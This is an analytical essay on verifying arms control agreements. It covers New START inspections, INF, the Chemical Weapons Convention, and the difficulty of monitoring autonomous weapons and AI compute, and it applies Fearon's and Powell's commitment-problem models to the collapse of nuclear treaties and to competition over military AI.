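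On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm from defence contracts, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but accepted that the department could choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

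Seventeen former officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, warning that it would "threaten all defense contractors" (Brandi Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) reviewed the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

Whoever wins, Anthropic's restriction was a weak limit on weapons. The California court found that it existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it could have missed a violation just as a rival state could. A supplier's refusal also binds only that supplier, and the department would need only one willing vendor to go ahead. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

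## Can compliance be checked?

The United States and Russia could check a reciprocal limit on long-range nuclear weapons because silos, submarines and bombers are large, few in number and hard to disguise. Autonomous weapons depend on software, which is small and easy to copy or change, so the methods that worked for missiles do not transfer easily to them.

### How New START worked

New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. For missiles, both sides counted the mounted re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. A bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the official totals could understate both arsenals.

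When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States declared 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,537 on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. The United States had to remove warheads to comply, while Russia was already just under the limit. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* puts Russia's figures for March 2022 at 1,474 warheads on 526 missiles and bombers.

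Each government sent the other such figures twice a year, broken down by base. Between these exchanges, it reported changes such as, in the Arms Control Association's example, a bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By 2012 the two sides had exchanged more than 2,300 of these notifications, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

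Every missile and bomber had a permanent number, called a unique identifier. If inspectors found a number that was missing from the records, or a missile that the records placed elsewhere, they had evidence of an undeclared weapon or an unreported move.

Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight could be Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed weapons. The previous treaty, START I, had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that a Type One inspection combined two visits that START I had kept separate.

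The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* shows how little the two sides left to trust. A Type One inspection of a missile silo went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors landed at an agreed airport. Within four hours, their leader told the hosts which site they wanted to see, and the hosts had to restrict the movement of weapons there.
2. Both sides tested the hosts' satellite-navigation receivers at two known locations. The hosts chose one location and the inspectors chose the other. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the hosts kept.
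3. At the base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors picked one missile to check.
4. At the silo, the hosts opened the sealed case and took a reading. It had to match the silo's declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. This made it harder to take inspectors to the wrong silo.
5. The inspectors read the missile's identifier and counted its warheads. The hosts could put covers over the warheads to hide their design.
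6. If the hosts said that an object on the front of the missile was not nuclear, they could use a neutron detector to prove it.
7. The team recorded the results in a report, including any disagreements.

In August 2011, ten Russian inspectors visited Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to check its Minuteman III missiles. The base had 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*.

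Inspectors who check only ten missiles a year can still detect a large violation. If a state secretly mounts extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, one random check has a 5% chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten checks have a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of finding at least one.

| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of detection in one year | Chance of detection in three years |
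|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that inspectors choose at random and that crews cannot remove the extra warheads in time. A few hidden warheads might escape notice for years, but they would matter little to a country that already had 1,500. Edward Warner, who represented the Defense Secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate that the risk of exposure would itself deter cheating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

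The end of inspections under New START showed unusually clearly what they had contributed. Russia refused to admit American inspectors from 2022 and stopped sending data and notifications in February 2023, so the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence sources. U.S. officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). But they thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and they could not determine whether it had complied.

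So American intelligence could rule out a large violation without Russian cooperation, but not a small one. The department admitted that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt either. It also did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American security.

### Why a complete ban is easier to check

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After the deadline for destroying them, a single confirmed sighting was proof of a breach. Under New START, a photograph of one missile could not show whether a side was complying, because each side was allowed hundreds.

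The two sides still needed inspectors because these missiles were small and could move at night to avoid satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The eventual treaty was less intrusive. It let Americans monitor one Soviet missile plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

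Missiles at Soviet bases posed a similar problem. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspections ended after 13 years, and each side then relied on its own intelligence.

A complete ban has a disadvantage too. If neither side is supposed to have a weapon, even a small hidden force could give the cheater a large advantage, which was Schelling's worry about deep cuts. Spotting a weapon also doesn't resolve a dispute about compliance if governments disagree about what they have seen. Washington and Moscow later agreed that a Russian missile existed, but Russia denied that it could fly 500 kilometres.

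### Revealing enough without revealing too much

A state that wants to prove it isn't cheating could let inspectors go everywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors might also learn how to attack a base or how weak the host's other forces are. This risk, along with fear of cheating, helps explain why states seldom limit their weapons. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch violations without endangering the inspected state.

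Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each round, a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the cheater gains G, compared with its position after being punished. If it does not succeed, the rival still detects the attempt with probability τ. S is the value that the agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and the rival can use it to reward compliance. With δ as the discount factor again, the monitoring is good enough if

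δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the cheater's expected gain, and the left-hand side is its expected loss. The cheater loses the reward if its programme succeeds and becomes public, or if its rival catches it first.

If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, G = 5 and S = 1, the condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.35, so the rival must detect at least 32% of unsuccessful attempts. If a secret programme is twice as likely to succeed in each round, the requirement rises to 86%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

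A state will also refuse inspections if its rival could learn enough from them to gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes any level of openness high enough to expose cheating is too high to be safe, and then no agreement is possible.

In the model, states could always reach an agreement if inspections had no military drawbacks, however tempting it was to cheat. They could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This conclusion may be too strong, because the model leaves out the possibility that a state becomes weaker while it relies on an agreement. For example, a government that had closed its missile factories would respond to cheating more slowly than one that had never stopped building.

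Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In recordings of their private meetings, Iraqi leaders discussed whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

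Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared the country was, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

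The CIA noticed the same problem in 1951, when it reported that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets. The INF treaty became possible after both governments decided that limited inspections were safe. Technology was part of the reason, but Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

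These cases are good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors will learn, but weaker evidence that this worry was decisive. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so the United States had other reasons to doubt it. Three examples that Coe and Vaynman chose also cannot show how often the problem prevents agreements, although the arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

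Weisiger suggests in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the problem may be worse for countries with few nuclear weapons. If a country has only ten missiles and an enemy learns where they are, the enemy may be able to destroy them all.

### Which weapons can states monitor?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) identifies two features of a technology that make this problem better or worse. Distinguishability is how easily observers can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is widespread, inspectors checking one weapon will also see many other things.

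Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some appear more than once because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft and artillery: states rely on intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: narrow rules with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern spacecraft: almost no agreements |

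They call the bottom-right group the "dead zone", and anti-satellite weapons are an example. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve this problem but would reveal too much about other American systems.

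The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret programme.

Most of the evidence fits the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe made the classifications themselves, and other causes are hard to rule out. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to the Soviet Union starting to put military missiles in underground silos while still launching spacecraft from open pads. Both changes happened in the same years, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

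Autonomous weapons seem to belong in the dead zone. Many military drones already resemble civilian ones, and a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same airframe with different software. An observer can't reliably distinguish them by checking for a radio link to a pilot, because a remotely piloted drone can use a fibre-optic cable instead, and an autonomous one can keep its radio on.

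Vaynman and Volpe expect the same difficulty with military AI in general. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, so states could monitor it. That might be true of a secret government project in its own data centres, but it is less plausible if companies continue to train the most capable systems on the same computers they use for their commercial products.

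### Checks on autonomous weapons

Logs of attacks would provide the most direct evidence of human control. A weapon could record what its sensors detected, what it showed the operator, and when the operator approved the strike. Investigators could then find attacks that nobody had approved, or an operator who had approved dozens of targets within a minute. But they could not tell how carefully the operator had thought about each decision. A state could also edit the records or use weapons without recorders, and a weapon that explodes on impact would have to transmit its log before then. Few governments would hand an enemy records of their sensors, tactics and targets during a war, so logs may be more useful to a country's own courts and commanders than to its rivals.

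Test records could show whether a state had tried a weapon against decoys, civil vehicles or surrendering soldiers, how often the weapon made mistakes, and whether engineers had tested it without an operator. But the records describe only the software that the engineers tested, which the owner could replace the next day. Examining the software itself cannot prove compliance either, because researchers who study the internal workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that other experts would accept as conclusive, according to Fujimoto and Benz. A complete set of test results would also show an enemy how to fool the weapon.

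States could count platforms without inspecting their software. They could give large drones and uncrewed ships unique identifiers, declare their locations, and let inspectors check a sample, as they did with missiles. This could expose undeclared platforms, but not which of the declared ones could choose their own targets. It would also work badly for small drones, because civilian factories make so many of them and soldiers can arm them quickly.

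A cap on numbers could still limit the damage autonomous weapons might do, since it would apply regardless of their software. Limits on range would keep some of them from reaching distant cities or missile bases. Observers can estimate range from an aircraft's size and test flights, though they may miss a larger battery or a lighter payload. These estimates would not show whether a short-range drone was hunting people on its own.

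Monitoring computing hardware suits a different problem, the training of the most advanced AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of chips, licences to use them, and hardware that stops working after a set number of calculations. One threshold under discussion is 10²⁵ operations for a single training run. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would take 10²⁵/(4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cheater with 1,000 chips would need about 290 days, so inspectors would have more time to find the site, but it would be smaller and less visible.

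Such monitoring could detect an undeclared run in a large data centre, although a state might divide the work among several sites. It could not show whether someone intended to use the resulting model for medicine or for war. It would also probably miss the software in most autonomous weapons. For example, a program that recognises tanks from a drone can be small enough to train far below any threshold meant for the most advanced models.

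Fixed thresholds also become outdated. For one image-recognition test, better methods halved the computing power needed every nine months. At that rate, a model that first took 10²⁵ operations to train would take a sixteenth of that after three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold when models reach the same performance with less computing power.

Better monitoring may not lead to agreement either. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The records that proved compliance might also reveal how fast each country could mobilise its computers or how a laboratory organised its experiments. AI could extract more of these secrets from the same data, including data that a rival had stored years earlier. Each country might therefore release less, which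 would leave more doubt about cheating and lead the other side to ask for more access.

Daley wants states to design systems that reveal whether a country has complied and as little else as possible, and to test how much other information they leak. Nobody has shown that this can work against a determined government. Inspectors also need to detect violations early. If they discover a training run after its owner has finished and copied the model, they can no longer stop the violation. In the earlier arms-race game, slower detection similarly increased the gain from cheating.

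Even with good instruments, governments have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements, since the scientific evidence did not require either. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's test ban left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

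### Agreements without oversight

Many arms control agreements have no formal checks at all. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements into four levels:

- Verified compliance: an independent body can inspect what states report.
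- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation: states can raise concerns but have no binding procedure.
- No oversight: the agreement provides for none of these.

Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight, the largest share of the four categories. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

Wan and colleagues produced the analysis during a two-day research event in April 2026, and its categories are loose. They describe the SALT agreements of the 1970s as part of the growth of independent inspection, although the superpowers used their own satellites to verify them. In one heading, they also misstate 40% of agreements as 40% of regulated weapons. The count gives a minor border agreement the same weight as a treaty that covers thousands of warheads.

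An agreement without formal oversight may still be easy to monitor. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections because battleships were easy to spot without them. The 40% figure therefore shows that states often accept limits without formal checks, but not that those limits went unmonitored. It also does not show whether states obeyed those agreements less often, which would be more useful to know.

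### Inspections under an unconditional ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention backs its unconditional ban with thorough inspections. Each party must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

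Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of poison gas have civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed negotiators to protect their trade secrets. Under the resulting rules, any party can demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The host cannot refuse outright, but it can cover equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. No government requested one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years.

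A state that discovers its neighbour's secret stockpile must still destroy its own. But it can use the evidence to issue protective equipment to its soldiers, impose sanctions or ask the other parties to suspend the neighbour's rights.

It's easier for inspectors to confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared than to prove that it has no others. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and other countries had removed its declared chemicals by the middle of 2014. But in 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017.

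### Whether a norm needs verification

A state that refuses on moral grounds to let machines kill people may want to know what its rivals are doing only to prepare its defences. Other governments may follow the same rule mainly because they fear blame, and they will fear it less if nobody can prove they broke the rule.

The earlier violation cost, c, can show this difference. Let m be the part that a state pays even if nobody finds out, such as guilt or resistance from its own officers. Let r be the damage to its reputation if others establish what it did, and q the probability that they do. Then

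c = m + qr.

In the arms-race game, a state holds back against a restrained rival if c is above 2, and against an arming rival if c is above 4. If m is 1 and r is 4, the state holds back against a restrained rival only if q is above 25%, and against an arming rival only if q is above 75%. If m is 5, it holds back against either rival, whatever q is.

Compliance with a rule about use can be checked after an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and nerve agents leave traces in soil and blood. Investigators may still have to establish who was responsible, but they do not need to inspect every factory beforehand. Vaynman and Volpe recommend such rules for technologies that states cannot monitor in advance, although states can then respond only after an attack.

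Autonomy makes even this later evidence hard to obtain. Wreckage may show who made a drone, and sometimes who launched it, but may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. In the Libyan case of 2020, UN investigators reported that the munitions could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not make clear whether any had selected a target alone.

A strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 shows that the role of AI in choosing a target is also hard to check. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, most of them children. According to a Military Times investigation cited by Wan and colleagues, the likely cause was an American targeting system that used AI and outdated information and still classified the school as a military compound. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and using software to help choose its target does not make it an autonomous weapon. Outsiders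 could identify the missile, but only people with access to American records could establish how much the officers had relied on the software.

A treaty could deal with this by placing the burden of proof on the attacker. A state whose weapon killed people would have to produce a record of the human decision, and the other parties would treat a missing record as a violation. Rivals would not need to inspect the weapon before a war. The attacker would still have to disclose part of how it fights, and its enemies would have to trust whoever examined the record.

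## Do reciprocal agreements survive shifts in power?

Inspectors can report what a rival has today, but not what it will demand once it is stronger. A reciprocal limit can therefore break down even when each side knows the other is complying.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the American political scientist James Fearon, examines why states fight. Because war is costly, two states that agreed about their chances would both do better by settling for roughly what each expected to win. Fearon found two main reasons why they sometimes fail to settle. First, each has a motive to exaggerate its strength or determination, so the other may misjudge it. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which they understand each other perfectly but still can't rely on each other to keep a deal.

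His main example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has the upper hand, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later. The rising state would be willing to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that.

German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power in this way. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

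### A worked example

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism can explain coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by force.

Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. A now has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from war.

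If A waits, its chance will fall to 40% next year and stay there. B will then have a 60% chance and could expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from fighting, so it will never accept less than 5. That leaves at most 5 for A. The most B can credibly offer is the entire prize this year and 5 from next year onwards:

1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

A does better by fighting. B could promise more, but both states know that it would break the promise once it was stronger.

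If A's chance of winning will fall only to 60%, B can expect just 3 from a later war, which leaves up to 7 for A. Peace can then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 to A, so the two states can reach a deal.

| A's chance of winning next year | Most that peace can credibly offer A | A's payoff from war now |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.3 | 6 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 6 |
| 20% | 3.7 | 6 |

The break-even point is about 46%. Under Powell's condition, the agreement also fails after a fall to 40%, because the shift in power is larger than the surplus. B can secure 2 by force today and 5 next year, so the shift is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, while the surplus is 10 − (6 + 2) = 2.

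The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If A's chance fell from 70% to 40% in three yearly steps of ten points, B could give A the whole prize for three years and 5 after that, which is worth about 6.4 today, and A would accept. Larger losses from war also make peace easier to keep. If fighting made each side lose 2 instead of 1, A would expect only 5 from war, while B could offer it 6.4 in peace even with the sudden fall.

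A state that no longer wants to keep an arms treaty can usually leave it without going to war. A state that expects to fall behind can leave and build weapons while it is still ahead, and a state that has pulled ahead can leave because it no longer needs its rival's restraint. Leaving is far less damaging to either state than a war, so a shift in power too small to start a war may still end a treaty.

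### Why military AI makes this harder

The repeated game used earlier assumed the same payoffs every year, so a victim of cheating could always respond. That assumption is reasonable for missiles, which take years to build, but less so for AI if a government expects a new system to change the military balance within months.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's model to superintelligence. It argues that a country which developed superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive advantage over all others. No coalition could then punish it for breaking earlier agreements. Other governments might therefore attack first, even if they would have been happy to share the technology's benefits under a promise they could trust. Rivals may also misjudge each other's progress, because they can't see which algorithms a data centre runs.

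The estimate of a decisive advantage is a guess, but a state can act on its fears even if the feared shift never comes. Suppose A thinks B's AI programme is equally likely to fail, leaving A's odds of winning at 70%, or to succeed, cutting them to 20%. On average, B could leave A with 5.5 next year, so peace now is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95 to A. A still prefers war, even though there is an even chance that it would lose nothing by waiting.

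First-strike advantages create a similar problem. Powell points out that a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. Autonomous systems that could disable an enemy's forces in a surprise attack would make waiting more dangerous for both sides. Better target-recognition software for a drone is less likely to do this, because rivals can copy it and each improvement may be small. The problem is therefore worse for the most advanced AI than for many ordinary autonomous weapons.

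The most direct remedy is to limit the source of the shift. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by restricting its own growth, because this can avoid an attack. For the same reason, states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. If B accepted a limit that kept A's chance at 60%, both could avoid war. For advanced AI, the obvious thing to limit is computing power, if states can monitor it.

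But a concession can also give its recipient more power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. A government asked to surrender advanced chips might reason in the same way. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that states can avoid war through a series of small concessions if each one changes the military balance only slightly. The danger is a concession that changes the balance suddenly, so gradual limits on chips may be safer than one large transfer.

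Short treaties would help more with uncertain shifts in power than with expected ones. Governments would not have to predict the next 20 years, and both sides could renew if a feared breakthrough did not happen. But short treaties would do little about a shift that everyone expects, because the declining state knows it will negotiate the next treaty from a weaker position. In the worked example, B's promises are worthless because it can already renegotiate every year.

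Review clauses have the same weakness if they only reopen the bargain. They work better if the parties agree beforehand on what will trigger a change and how the limits will adjust. Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed one example, an adjustable computing threshold. The rising state could still refuse to comply, but it would have to break a specific rule.

The online essay also suggests building AI that would refuse to help its own government dominate other countries. This would solve the commitment problem if it worked, but rivals would need proof that nobody could retrain the system.

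### How the nuclear treaties ended

The history of nuclear treaties provides evidence on whether shifts in power end agreements. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended New START in 2023, three years before it expired.

| Ending | Cheating | Changed technology | Other states | Domestic politics |
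|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Russia was complying | Interceptors had improved | North Korea and Iran were developing missiles | Congress had made national missile defence official policy in 1999 |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile | A minor factor | China had many missiles of the banned ranges | Long-standing critics of the treaty held senior posts |
| New START suspension, 2023 | Russia had already blocked inspections | A minor factor | Russia complained about British and French forces | Putin presented the decision as a response to Western support for Ukraine |
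| New START expiry, 2026 | Russia had withheld data and inspections | Russia had new weapons that the treaty did not cover | China was expanding its arsenal | Trump wanted an agreement of his own |

The end of the ABM Treaty fits the theory best. In 1972 the two superpowers had roughly equal forces, and each feared that missile defences would provoke the other to build more missiles. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone and Russia was much weaker. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice to withdraw, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but not a threat to Russia. Washington abandoned a limit it disliked once Moscow could no longer impose much of a penalty. Its interest in missile defence also mattered, because without it even a stronger America would have had little reason to leave.

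Russia responded the day after the withdrawal took effect by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. But the United States and Russia still reached other agreements, signing a short treaty on warheads in 2002 and New START in 2010.

Cheating explains more of the INF Treaty's collapse. The United States had accused Russia of violations since 2014, but Russia did not correct them. China gave the United States a second reason to leave. It had never joined the treaty, and most of its land-based missiles had ranges that the treaty denied to the United States. Sixteen days after the United States withdrew, the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range that the treaty had banned. Fearon's model has only two players, so it leaves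 out this kind of shift in power, in which a bargain between two states can lose its value to one of them because an outsider has grown stronger.

Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 fits the theory poorly, because neither side's long-range nuclear forces had changed much. Putin was using the treaty to punish Washington for supporting Ukraine, and he complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help. Russia stopped the inspections but promised to keep to the treaty's caps, which suggests that it still valued the limit on American warheads.

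New START also expired because it allowed only one five-year extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. But Thomas DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, said he would have opposed another extension anyway. In a speech that the UN published as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he argued that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate". New START did not cover China's weapons, Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, or Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and nuclear torpedo. DiNanno also accused China of using the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal.

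China's nuclear arsenal has grown, but it is unclear how decisive that growth was in New START expiring without a replacement. In January 2026, Trump told The New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia without China (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). If he would have accepted a two-party treaty, China's growth did not make one impossible, but it did give officials who disliked New START a strong reason not to replace it quickly.

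### After New START

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for another year without a treaty. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Liang also describes reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

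Such a pledge has little besides reciprocity to support it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, point out that it came without the treaty's definitions or checks, so each government can decide for itself which weapons count. They expect that American submarines could return to sea with more warheads without Russia knowing.

DiNanno called the expiry of New START "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint" and said the United States could expand its current forces and field new theatre-range nuclear weapons, which are meant for regional wars. The United States also has stored warheads that it could load onto existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster if a race began. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the failure to extend the treaty on American readiness to load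 the stored warheads, according to the Russian state media report *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (Sputnik, 2026).

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons. The review may also reduce the requirement that long-range forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, a requirement that has been a major reason for America to build more weapons. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, said that since both America and China had nuclear weapons, nobody could "absolutely dominate". If that view prevails, America will have less need to match every new Chinese missile, but it may become readier to use tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war.

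In June, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said Moscow had noticed American signals about two-way talks, but the United States would have to change its policy towards Russia before talks could begin, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. In their joint declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, they "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date for talks and no limits on any weapon. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

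The three countries had made almost the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, together with Britain and France, so only the promise of dialogue was new. But a day later, Ryabkov said that although the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)).

### Why three unequal arsenals are harder

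Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, compares American, Russian and Chinese forces. The American and Russian figures for missiles and bombers are the last the two governments exchanged, in September 2022. The Chinese figures combine a Pentagon estimate with his own.

| | All warheads | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 | 659 |
| Russia | About 4,600 | 540 |
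| China | More than 600 | About 492, or 642 if every launcher is loaded |

Two rivals can agree on equal numbers, but three may each have a different idea of what counts as equal. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, because it might have to fight both, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If the United States and Russia have equal numbers, any Chinese warheads leave the United States short of the combined total. However sincere the governments are, they can meet both demands only if China has no warheads.

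China would not accept an arsenal permanently far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, rejected nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" and said that Washington and Moscow had to make cuts first. His *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian* described China's nuclear modernisation as self-defence. But the United States and Russia have little reason to cut towards China's level while they expect it to keep rising. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and a promise to stop at that number would be hard to believe until China stopped building.

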